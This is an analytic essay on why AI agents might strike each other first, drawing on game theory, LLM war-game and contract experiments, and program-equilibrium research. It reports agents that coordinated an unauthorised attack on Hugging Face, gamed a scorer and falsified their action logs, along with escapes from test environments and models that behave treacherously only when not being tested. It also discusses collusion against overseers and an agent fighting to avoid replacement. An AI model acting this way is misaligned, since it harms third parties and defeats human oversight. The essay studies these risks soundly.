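In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe two obstacles that also apply to promises between AI agents.

The first problem, which they call the power shift problem, is that a reassurance has to keep working after the side that gave it has become much stronger. While others can still punish a state, they can learn little from its behavior about what it will do once they can't. A penalty may also become trivial. For example, a fine that would hurt a state today might hardly matter if AI makes its economy grow enormously. In the simplest version of their model, an aggressive state keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what the state would gain by dominating its rival, and that gain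 may be enormous.

The type shift problem is that a party's aims can change after it has made a promise. Game theorists call a player's hidden characteristics its type, and the standard models of reassurance assume that the type stays the same. In Fearon's model, a preventive strike can make sense even though the two sides' motives never change and each side understands the other's perfectly. In practice, governments replace their decision-makers, and those who remain may want different things once they have more power. Patell and Guest conclude that a signal that would be believable from a party with fixed aims may not be from one whose aims can change.

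Even a small chance of a type shift can make an attack worthwhile when the balance of power stays the same. Suppose that A's chance of winning an open fight is always 0.4 and that B gets 0.6 of the prize in each period of peace. As before, war destroys a fifth of the prize and γ is 0.95, so fighting now is worth 9.6 to B. In each period, however, there is a probability *q* that A's principal replaces it with a hostile version that disables B without warning and takes everything. Peace is then worth:

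0.6/(1 − 0.95(1 − *q*))

This is 12 if *q* is zero, but falls below 9.6 once *q* exceeds about 1.3%. A can offer B a larger share to compensate for the risk, but the version of A that makes the offer may no longer exist when that share is due.

Type shift is a particular problem for AI agents because their developers can retrain, copy and replace them. Retraining can change an agent's goals while its name and record of good behaviour stay the same. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. A rival that tested the agent yesterday would therefore need evidence that nobody had altered it since.

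Copying makes it unclear who is bound by the promise. A company could run one copy of an agent under strict orders not to attack and give another copy different orders or further training. Inspecting the first copy would not reveal this. Patell and Guest argue that, between states, a rival would need to know that there are no powerful systems it hasn't been told about, which might require monitoring large amounts of computing power across a whole country.

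Replacing a model can cause a power shift and a type shift at once, because the new model may be stronger and have different aims. AI systems increasingly help develop their successors, so a guarantee could in theory pass from one generation to the next if each system refused to help build a successor without it. Patell and Guest expect this to be extremely difficult and warn that it could be dangerous. Developers may need to correct a system's goals to prevent accidents, and a mechanism that makes good principles permanent could do the same to bad ones.

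The prospect of replacement could also affect what the current agent does. Powell shows that a faction in power may take its country to war, even when the country would do better to settle, if winning makes the faction more likely to stay in power. An agent that wanted to keep operating might have a similar motive to fight if it expected its principal to replace it in peacetime but not during a fight.

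An agent's behaviour can also change without any retraining. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that a system may learn a goal that matches its designers' intentions during training but leads to different behaviour in a new environment. An agent that has just become much stronger than its rival may face a situation its training never covered. If it then behaved differently, the rival would be in as much danger as if the agent's goals had changed, even though they had not.

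### Would AIs and humans go to war?

Goldstein, a philosopher, uses the bargaining model to argue that war between AIs and humanity is relatively likely. He considers AIs that have goals in conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and have roughly human levels of power. He leaves out much stronger AIs because they would lose so little by fighting humans that they would have hardly any reason to bargain.

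The first cause of war Goldstein gives is information failure. Humans and AIs could easily disagree about who would win a war between them. People find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to understand how they work internally, and such a war would involve new weapons and have no precedent. The two sides might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

Power shifts are the second cause. AI capabilities tend to grow with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AIs might speed up this growth by improving themselves. Any deal would have to survive changes in relative power that both sides can see coming. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay about states racing to build superintelligence, similarly treats commitment problems as the more serious of Fearon's two causes of war.

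The third cause is a lack of focal points, which are obvious solutions that each side expects the other to choose. Human enemies have sometimes limited their wars by sparing cities or stopping at a border. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, so they would have less to base such limits on. It is less clear that this makes war more likely to start. In the bargaining model, a more destructive war leaves a wider range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, so a lack of limits could make wars less frequent but more destructive.

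These arguments apply less directly to two AI agents. Agents built on similar models might interpret evidence similarly, and they could agree to leave certain servers or backups alone. But they would face the power shift problem just as humans and AIs would, perhaps more often if both changed models frequently.

Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities more carefully, limiting how fast they grow, designing AIs to analyse information as humans do, and perhaps giving AIs territory or a place in democratic institutions. Limiting growth most directly reduces the motive for a preventive attack, since an agent has less reason to attack now if it doesn't expect to be much weaker later.

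The main reply is that conflict harms both sides, so capable agents have a strong reason to avoid it and may be good at doing so. Goldstein himself accepts that most conflicts don't end in war. A capable agent might notice a trade that people would miss, or share a new model with its rival before the rival feels threatened. Fearon also doubted that two sides that both preferred mutual restraint would fight merely because each feared that the other would attack out of fear. He thought they could easily solve this problem by communicating.

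Greater intelligence is most likely to prevent conflicts caused by poor information, since more capable agents may be better at judging each other's strength. It is less likely to prevent conflicts caused by shifts in power. The two sides in Fearon's and Powell's models are perfectly rational and know each other's strength, but they can still fight because neither can commit itself to keeping a promise later. Greater intelligence would help in these cases only if it gave the agents better ways to make promises binding, such as credible guarantees about their later conduct.

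Perfect guarantees may not be necessary. Patell and Guest argue that reassurance becomes much easier if a rival is unsure whether the other side will gain a decisive advantage, or whether it would use one. If the rival expects to catch up, the promise only has to hold until then. Regular contact could help with changes in goals by giving each side fresh evidence of the other's aims.

The reply also assumes that fighting would be expensive, which may not be true for agents that can disable each other with a quick cyberattack. If fighting cost each side only $1 in the $100 example, the acceptable splits would run from $49 to $51. If each side then overestimated its chance of winning by two percentage points, each would value the fight at $51 and no deal would be possible.

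The cost of defence can also make peace worse than fighting. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. Two AI agents might similarly have to keep paying for defences against each other. If each had to spend $25 of its $50 share on defence, peace would leave it with $25, while a fight that removed the rival for good would be worth $30.

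## What language-model agents do when they can strike first

Language-model agents may strike first either more readily or less readily than the rational players in theories of war. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play 320 short games in which any agent could start a war.

### A game that ends at the first attack

In each game, copies of one model chose every period whether to attack or do nothing, without seeing each other's choice. The game ended after the first period with an attack, or after ten periods of peace. The prompt ranked the outcomes from best to worst, without giving numbers: attacking while the other agent did nothing, both doing nothing, both attacking, and doing nothing while the other agent attacked.

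In the baseline version, two agents played without knowing how many periods there would be. Three variants each changed one thing. One added a third agent, one told the agents there were exactly ten periods, and one let them post public messages. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played every version 20 times. The table shows the share of games that ended in war, meaning that at least one agent attacked. The single-model figures are derived from the totals Chupilkin gives with and without each model.

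| | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| **All models** | **65%** | **81.3%** | **100%** | **42.5%** |

The changes shifted every model's behavior in the same direction, but the models differed widely in the baseline, where Sonnet never attacked and GPT-5 nearly always went to war. Sonnet's restraint disappeared completely when the game had a known end.

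Most wars began at once, and agents that got through the first period usually kept the peace.

| | Wars (out of 80 games) | Began in the first period | Only one agent attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52 | 51 | 25 |
| Three agents | 65 | 59 | 14 |
| Known end | 80 | 60 | 28 |
| Public messages | 34 | 33 | 27 |

Chupilkin credits the messages with reducing war, because agents used them to make pledges and build trust. The timing suggests another explanation. An agent could read a message only in the period after the other agent sent it, so no message could have prevented a first-period attack, yet first-period wars fell from 51 in the baseline games to 33 in the games with messages. After that, one war broke out in the 47 remaining games with messages and one in the 29 remaining baseline games, so the content of the messages made almost no measurable difference. The prompt's mention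 of a public channel may have been enough to make some models expect a longer relationship.

Wars were also more one-sided in the version with messages. Both agents attacked in about half of the baseline wars, but in only 7 of the 34 wars with messages. In the other 27, one agent held back and got the worst outcome. Chupilkin infers that communication works especially well against mutual first strikes. However, two agents that each attack less often will also attack at the same time less often, so no special explanation is needed.

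### The reasons the agents gave

Each agent also had to explain its choice in a private log. GPT-5 often reasoned from the worst case, writing that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff." Sonnet argued that a long run of second-best outcomes was worth more than one best outcome that ended the game. With three agents, more of the explanations mentioned the danger that another agent would attack first.

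Chupilkin sorted the explanations by recurring phrases. In the baseline, 50.8% were about cooperating because the end was unknown, and 27.9% were about precaution or pre-emption. These shares mostly describe the 28 peaceful games, which supplied about 84% of the explanations because ten periods of peace produced 20 explanations and a war in the first period produced only two.

When the last period was known in advance, many agents used backward induction. Both agents will attack in the tenth and final period because they have no future left to protect. Restraint in the ninth period then gains nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Gemini followed this argument and concluded that it should attack immediately.

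The argument is sound if only the final outcome counts, but the rules don't specify whether payoffs add up from one period to the next. Suppose they do, with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, and that agents earn nothing more once an attack ends the game. Two agents that hold back for nine periods and both attack in the tenth get 9 × 3 + 1 = 28 each. An agent that attacks in the first period gets at most 4. The models may have misapplied the standard proof, which is for a game that continues after a betrayal.

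Some agents proposed rules for keeping the peace. One GPT-5 agent suggested that neither side should attack without first announcing "ATTACK NEXT ROUND." This rule would have removed the advantage of surprise, but nothing obliged either agent to follow it. GPT-5 agents proposed procedures of this kind in about 29% of their public messages and openly argued for attack or pre-emption in about 49%.

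An agent's written reasons are also incomplete evidence of why it acted. The models that Shi and colleagues tested often departed from the actions they had announced, and the researchers had another model read the explanations in 20,428 of those cases. For most of the tested models, most of the explanations showed little or no sign that the agent had noticed it was breaking a promise. A rival that monitored an agent's reasoning for signs of betrayal could miss many such cases.

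### What the game cannot show

Chupilkin's ranking makes attacking the best choice in any single period, even against an agent that is certain to hold back. This ranking resembles the version of the strike game in which a first strike is worth more than peace. The experiment therefore can't show whether agents that prefer peace to a successful attack would still strike out of fear. Testing that would require a prompt that ranks mutual restraint first.

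The messages are also non-binding, so the game tests only cheap talk. The prompts are a few lines long and don't mention a principal, the damage an attack would do or any chance that it would fail. Chupilkin checked that no single model was responsible for the results, but did not test other wordings of the prompts. Each model played only copies of itself, so the results don't show how agents from different developers would play against each other.

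In *Emergence World* (2026), agents lived for days in a simulated town where they could hit, threaten and rob each other and burn each other's property. In a town of Grok agents, the first punch came within hours, the victim hit back immediately, and chains of retaliation lasted for the whole run. Kade, an agent running on Claude Sonnet, broke no rules in 1,826 actions among other Claude agents. In a mixed town, another agent burned down Kade's home and the library twice, and Kade responded with a threat. The threat was a mild reaction, but Kade's record among similar agents had not predicted it.

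Earlier war games also found that language models tend to escalate. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which agents ran eight simulated nations. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, even from neutral starting conditions. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites another 2024 experiment, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts facing the same US–China crisis. It also describes a study of nearly 32,000 decisions in which OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, even when this was disastrous for them, but GPT-5 was the most warlike model in Chupilkin's games.

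Such differences make it risky to apply any of these results to newer models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and found that how much the models cooperated varied by developer and generation. OpenAI has already released successors to GPT-5, one of which took part in the July attack described below.

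### Agents that can sign binding pacts

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *CoopEval* whether binding arrangements help models cooperate. Six models played four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone gains from cooperation but each player gains more by defecting. Without any arrangement, all the newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, defected almost every time. This suggests that the Sonnet model in Chupilkin's study was peaceful more because it expected future interaction than because it was generally reluctant to attack.

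The researchers then added one arrangement at a time. Agents could play repeatedly with the same partner, or with changing partners whose records they could see. They could also hand their decision to a mediator, a program that chooses for them according to a published plan and can cooperate only if the others have handed over their decisions too. Finally, they could sign a contract that moved points between them depending on what each one did. Agents proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

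| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Changing partners, with records | 23–32% |
| Same partner, repeated | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

A contract can work like the forfeit in the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, except that the victim receives the payment. In this study's version of the game, a lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets 0. If the contract makes the defector pay its victim 2, the victim gets as much as it would from mutual cooperation, so neither player has to trust the other.

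When Tewolde and colleagues let the more successful models gradually replace the others, repetition, mediators and contracts all brought cooperation close to 100%. Without any of these arrangements, the same process almost eliminated cooperation. The researchers proved that all of these arrangements can support cooperation between rational players, but noted that it is also stable for everyone to reject the contract and defect.

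They also tried a stag hunt, the same kind of game as the strike game in which both agents prefer peace. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the better outcome, even though neither could gain by betraying a cooperative partner. Contracts were the only arrangement that didn't solve the problem for GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, perhaps because the extra rules confused them. Less capable agents might therefore do better with a simple pact than a detailed one.

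The wording and enforcement of a pact also matter. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents crossed a board of coloured squares, using a chip of the right colour for each move. An agent could promise to supply chips for some of its partner's later moves but could refuse when the time came. Agents broke 32% of these promises on average, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

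In another version, the agents negotiated a contract before the game, and a program transferred the promised chips automatically. An agent that didn't have the chips it had promised lost all its points. Average joint scores rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each agent needed the other's help, both reached the goal 79% of the time, up from 61% without a contract.

Contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract, with both agents finishing only 46% of the time. A separate model read the whole negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered a move. Agents seem to have failed mainly because they assumed the agreement was enough and stopped making the additional trades they needed. A vague non-aggression pact might create similar false confidence if each agent assumed it covered more than it did.

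When one agent could finish alone and the other couldn't, enforceable contracts raised the weaker agent's score by 68% and had no significant effect on the stronger one's. The stronger agent may therefore have little reason to sign unless it fears losing its advantage. Wyse and colleagues ran most combinations of model, board and contract only once, and always paired a model with itself.

Some experiments let agents choose whether to punish others or whether to be subject to punishment. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents contributed to a common fund and could punish each other. Punishment raises contributions in experiments with people, but here it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that could be compared. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which agents chose between a group that punished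 free-riders and one that didn't. Models trained to reason at length chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents chose the group with punishment and cooperated. If enforcement is optional, the agents most in need of restraint may therefore opt out.

None of these binding pacts covers a move that disables the other side, and no published experiment seems to combine a first strike with a pact of this kind. In these games, the software that enforces the contract is always still running after a defection, so it can collect what the defector owes. An agent that had lost its servers couldn't collect, so someone else would have to. In a separate group of experiments, models write programs that read each other, and these programs take the place of the outside enforcer.

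### Attacks on real systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents exploit software flaws. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, after spending six days at OpenAI.

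OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to work in isolation. Some had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the test. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Those that joined recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but at least one agent judged it malicious and refused to take part.

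In this incident, hundreds of agents broke limits that they understood. They weren't striking pre-emptively, since Hugging Face was a bystander and they had no reason to fear an attack from it. Even so, the incident shows that a principal who orders its agent never to attack has no guarantee that the agent will obey when the order stands in the way of its task.

The test conditions make it hard to estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use. According to ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*, OpenAI said in July that the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, ran "with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes." Models with their usual safeguards might have stopped earlier. But a rival would have to consider that a developer can weaken those safeguards at any time, which is a form of the type shift problem.

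The investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the analysis of very long records. Their data left out a small part of the activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. But they had access to more than a thousand unredacted records, far more than one company would normally show another.

Three of the investigators' findings suggest that promises between agents would be hard to verify. Agents from separate runs formed a large group, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for it, so one agent's promise would be weak evidence of what it might do as part of a group. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records that the investigators evaluated contained some falsification, all of it on a small scale. Finally, the agents'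 motives were hard to establish even afterwards. OpenAI said in July that the agents wanted the test solutions, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mostly wanted to understand the scorer.

Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents had already left notes for each other during training runs in May. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the system the agents had used, and within days they found another way to communicate. A rival that accepted isolation as a guarantee would therefore need to know that the isolation still held, not just that the developer had set it up.

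Other developers besides OpenAI have had similar problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a METR report from May that documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide their actions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied models and information for the report. The count alone can't show how common such behaviour is, because that also depends on how often agents had the opportunity.

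In its August report, OpenAI acknowledged that agents without proper safeguards can "take dangerous actions that no human directed." TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* lists the company's planned measures, including tighter limits on internet access, stronger isolation, more monitoring of agents' reasoning and quicker pauses after security alerts. These measures restrict what agents can do instead of relying on their obedience, but they may not be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported on 1 September that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, and that researchers did not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

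## Promises conditioned on the other agent's program

The contracts that helped language models cooperate relied on software that kept running after one side cheated. Two agents could do without this outside enforcer if each could read the program that decides what the other will do. Game theorists study this as a program game, in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and then picks an action for its player. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004, although *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the basic trick to other researchers in the 1980s.

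### A pact between identical programs

In the strike game where a first strike is worth 12, each agent does better by striking, whatever the other does. As before, each agent gets 10 from peace and 0 from a mutual strike, and an agent that holds back while the other strikes gets −10.

Suppose that both agents submit the program "hold back if your program is identical to mine, otherwise strike." The programs are identical, so both hold back and each agent gets 10. If only A switches to a different program, the two no longer match and B's program strikes. A then gets 0 if its new program strikes and −10 if it holds back. Both are worse than 10, so A has no reason to change its program, and neither does B.

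B's program reads A's program before either agent acts, so B doesn't have to survive an attack to punish it. The pact can therefore work between agents that meet only once.

Reading each other's code makes peace possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual attack is also stable. If B submits a program that always strikes, A can do no better than strike too. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, that any pair of fixed actions that is a Nash equilibrium of the original game remains stable when the players submit programs.

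The pact also fails if the two programs differ in any harmless way. If B's engineers rename a variable or add a comment, each program finds that the other is not an exact copy, and both strike. The two companies would have to use identical text, and a correction by one would break the pact until the other made it too. Oesterheld (2018) calls Tennenholtz's equilibrium "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice" in *Robust program equilibrium*.

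### Holding back on proof

A sturdier program would respond to what its rival will do, however the rival's code is written. Barasz and colleagues published one in 2014 that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will hold back against it. If it finds a proof, it holds back, and otherwise it strikes. As long as its rules of proof yield only true statements, it never holds back against a rival that strikes, so no rival can exploit it.

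It is less obvious what two copies of the cautious program do. Each needs a proof about the other, whose choice depends on a proof about the first. One might expect both searches to go round in circles and fail, so that both agents strike. A result in logic from 1955, Löb's theorem, shows that they hold back. Let P be the statement "this program holds back against its copy." According to the theorem, if a system of proof can establish that P is true whenever P is provable, then it can also prove P. The program's code is enough to establish this:

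1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The program's search then finds the proof, so the program holds back.
3. Therefore P is true.

So a proof of P exists, both programs find it, and both hold back. A search through every possible proof might never end, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the program still works if it considers only proofs up to some length, such as a million characters.

The same logic can also produce an unexpected war. A more trusting program might strike only if it can prove that the other will strike. Let P now be "this program strikes its copy." If P is provable, the program finds the proof and strikes, so P is true. Löb's theorem again implies that P is provable, so two copies of the trusting program attack each other. Duclaux and colleagues verified this result with Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs.

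They also settled the open question of what happens when the cautious program meets the trusting one. Swapping "hold back" and "strike" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into another of the same length. The two programs must therefore do opposite things when they meet. Since no program can exploit the cautious one, it must be the one that strikes.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) collects other surprising results of this kind and argues that game theory is still poorly equipped to predict what such programs do. Some outcomes remain unknown even for very short programs. One of Duclaux and colleagues' examples strikes only the trusting program. To show that this example will not strike, the cautious program must prove that a search will fail, and the proof may exceed its length limit. Whether the two make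 peace depends on an unsolved problem about the lengths of proofs.

The cautious program holds back against an agent that never strikes anyone, even though striking it would bring 12 instead of 10. Barasz and colleagues also designed a prudent program that strikes such an agent and gets the 12. The prudent program holds back only if it can also prove that the other agent would strike an unconditional attacker. An agent facing this program would be safer making a conditional promise than an unconditional one.

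### Running the other program first

Oesterheld's program needs no proofs. With a small probability *e*, it unconditionally refrains from attacking. Otherwise, it runs the other agent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies what that program does.

Without the chance of holding back outright, two copies would simulate each other forever. If *e* is 10%, each program in the chain has a one in ten chance of holding back without simulating anything, so the chain ends after ten programs on average. The last program holds back, the one that simulated it does the same, and so on back to the start. Two copies therefore always hold back, however small *e* is.

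Suppose that B submits this program and A submits one that always strikes. With probability *e*, B's program holds back and A gets 12. Otherwise, B's program simulates A's, which strikes, so B's program strikes too and A gets 0. A earns 12*e* on average, which is less than the 10 it would get from peace as long as *e* < 5/6. A cannot do better by randomizing between striking and holding back.

| *e* | Average number of programs in the chain between two copies | What an agent that always strikes earns | What it leaves the simulating agent |
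|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.12 | −0.1 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.2 | −1 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 | −5 |
| 5/6 | 1.2 | 10 | −8.3 |

The limit of 5/6 is enough to deter a rival that compares payoffs. Against an agent that attacks regardless of payoffs, a smaller *e* protects better but takes more computing power because it makes the chain longer.

Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The probability that the chain continues, 1 − *e*, takes the place of the discount factor γ. With the payoffs of the first Prisoner's Dilemma above, *e* can be at most 2/3, which matches the earlier condition that γ must be at least 1/3.

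Two agents can avoid attacking each other even if their developers choose different designs. Oesterheld later proved that the cautious, prudent and simulating programs don't attack one another, but that the copies-only program and any of these three attack each other.

| Program | Against its copy | Against a cautious, prudent or simulating program | Against an agent that always strikes | Against an agent that always holds back |
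|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies-only | Holds back | Strikes | Strikes | Strikes |
| Cautious | Holds back | Holds back | Strikes | Holds back |
| Prudent | Holds back | Holds back | Strikes | Strikes |
| Simulating | Holds back | Holds back | Strikes with probability 1 − *e* | Holds back |

The proof has one condition that could matter in practice. In Oesterheld's version, the prudent program requires proof that its rival would strike an unconditional attacker with at least a certain probability. The simulating program strikes such an attacker with probability 1 − *e*. If *e* is 10% and the prudent program requires 95%, the prudent program strikes, so two developers who both wanted peace could still end up at war because of a setting that neither thought important.

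Simulation gets harder with more than two agents. In a group of three, every program has to simulate the other two, and each simulated program starts two more simulations. If *e* is below 1/2, the simulations tend to multiply faster than they end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls this a "hydra."

### Revealing secrets only to a rival that will keep the peace

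These programs are designed for cases where both agents know what peace and war are worth. In the bargaining model of war, a fight can also start because one side doesn't know how strong the other is. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example in which one side could prove its strength but is afraid to.

Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 1, and war costs each of them 0.1. There is a 90% chance that country 2 is weak and would win a war 30% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is strong and would win 80% of the time. Country 1 doesn't know which, and it makes a single offer of a share of the territory. A weak country 2 would accept 0.2, and a strong one would accept nothing below 0.7. Country 1 expects 0.73 if it offers 0.2 and only 0.3 if it offers 0.7, so it makes the low offer. If country 2 is strong, it refuses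 and they fight. Country 2 then gets 0.7 on average and country 1 gets 0.1, although both would prefer a peaceful split that gave 0.8 to country 2 and 0.2 to country 1.

Country 2 could let in inspectors to show that it is strong. In many situations, having this option is enough to reveal a country's strength, because rivals treat a refusal as a sign of weakness. But here the inspectors would also learn which of two places is country 2's weak point, and country 1 could use that knowledge in a sneak attack. If country 2 would lose more from the sneak attack than it would gain by avoiding war, a strong country 2 keeps the inspectors out and fights.

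Di Giovanni and Clifton propose a program that reveals its owner's secrets only if the rival's program reveals its own in return and carries out the agreed settlement. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the rival. Country 2 can then show its strength safely, because country 1's program rules out the sneak attack. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that programs of this kind can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could get while the others were punishing it, including every settlement that both sides prefer to war.

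An AI agent might use the same method to reveal a flaw it has found in a rival's defences. If the rival's program committed the rival in advance to terms that reflected the flaw, the agent would get a fair settlement even if the rival then repaired the flaw.

Conditional disclosure thus removes wars caused by hidden strength and the temptation to lie about it. Because the programs also carry out the settlement, neither side has to fear that the other will cheat on a deal made today. Conditional disclosure doesn't help if the two sides disagree about what counts as a fair split, which could make their commitments incompatible. The model also assumes that both sides agree on how likely each kind of opponent is, but human or AI rivals may not. It covers only a single encounter, and if A's principal can replace the program after A has grown stronger, B has the same reason as before to attack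 early.

Di Giovanni and Clifton also built a version from programs that simulate each other. A shared source of randomness lets all the programs stop at the same time, which avoids the hydra. The programs never learn how deep in the chain they are, because a program that knew it was being simulated could hold back in the simulation and attack in reality. A cheat can still gain a little, up to about 2% of the largest payoff in the game if *e* is 1%.

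Sharing source code may also expose an agent's secrets to a rival. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy in a separate module that the agent can show without revealing the rest of its code. Alternatively, copies of both agents could inspect each other inside a sealed box that lets out only their decisions and erases its contents if a copy tries to pass on anything else.

### When the program is a neural network

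A language model's weights are a file, so an agent that had a rival's weights could check whether they were identical to its own. Two agents that run on the same model could therefore make a version of the copies-only pact. But agents with identical weights can have different orders, so the comparison would also have to include their instructions, memories and tools. Agents that work for competing principals would rarely match in all of these.

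Exact equality between programs might not be necessary. In 2023, Oesterheld and other researchers studied games in which each program receives only a single number measuring its similarity to the other program. The difficulty for language models is choosing a measure that tracks behaviour. Cheap retraining can undo a model's refusals, as Patell and Guest noted, so two models with almost the same weights may treat a rival very differently.

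Agents can't yet prove what a rival's large neural network will do. Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation because proving anything about such a network's output may be "difficult or impossible". An agent could run its rival's model and watch what it does. This helps only if the simulation includes all the information the rival would have at the time, and if the model can't tell the simulation from the real situation.

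Duclaux and colleagues show why this last condition matters. Suppose B can observe only how A's model behaves in a thousand test situations. A could submit a model that holds back in all of them and strikes in the real encounter. B's program would respond to it just as it would to a peaceful model with the same test results. If B's program holds back, A gets 12 instead of 10 by submitting the treacherous model, so the peace is not stable. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change their conduct without the other noticing, then even when they show each other their programs, the only stable outcomes in fixed actions are those of the original game, which here means mutual attack.

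In one experiment, eight simple programs played a Prisoner's Dilemma with varying amounts of information about which opponent they faced, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity). Each program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection at an information level of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed complete information to cooperate.

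The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on how the researchers measured similarity between them. Duclaux and colleagues say much work remains before the theory can apply to language models, and they hope that research into how networks compute their answers will help. They also worry that AI systems that understand each other well enough to trust one another could collude against the people who oversee them.

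### Language models that read and write strategies

An agent can read another agent's strategy, if it is written in readable form, without having to understand that agent's weights. Until recently, however, programs were bad at reading each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, and the top three programs ignored it and played at random.

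Language models read code much better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. This is close to asking whether a program would attack a peaceful rival. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they also replaced nearly all other meaningful names with random strings. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

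Suppose that each agent in the strike game had a reader that was right 88% of the time, whichever kind of program it read, and held back only if it judged the other program peaceful. An agent that always struck would be misjudged as peaceful 12% of the time and earn about 1.4 on average. Two peaceful agents would earn about 8 each, so an agent would do better to be peaceful. But if the two readers' errors were independent, at least one of the two peaceful agents would strike by mistake in about 23% of meetings, which would be far too often if a strike could destroy an agent.

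Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi K2 write programs for two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid. Before writing each new version, it saw the code its opponent had used in the previous round. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones that often wrote code mainly to mislead its reader. This didn't help them do much better than their opponents. In simulated populations, both cooperative and deceptive agents could remain competitive in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the coin game the agents told simply to maximise their payoff took over.

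These results are weak evidence that a pact against a first strike would work. The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when most of them reacted to the opponent's earlier moves. Two agents that could disable each other would have no earlier moves to react to. The experiment used a single model to write the programs, and it didn't test whether the code would do what its author had promised. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention earlier work in which agents trained by trial and error could see into each other and still didn't learn to cooperate.

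Glass wrote nine strategies in plain language instead of code. In each round, one player either shared a sum with another or took it all, and a language model read both strategies and decided what the first player would do. The winning strategy shared with exactly those players that would share with it. The strategy that always shared came second to last, and the one that always took came last. However, players lost little by sharing, since being shared with once made up for sharing about five times. The test would be harder if a first strike were worth more than peace.

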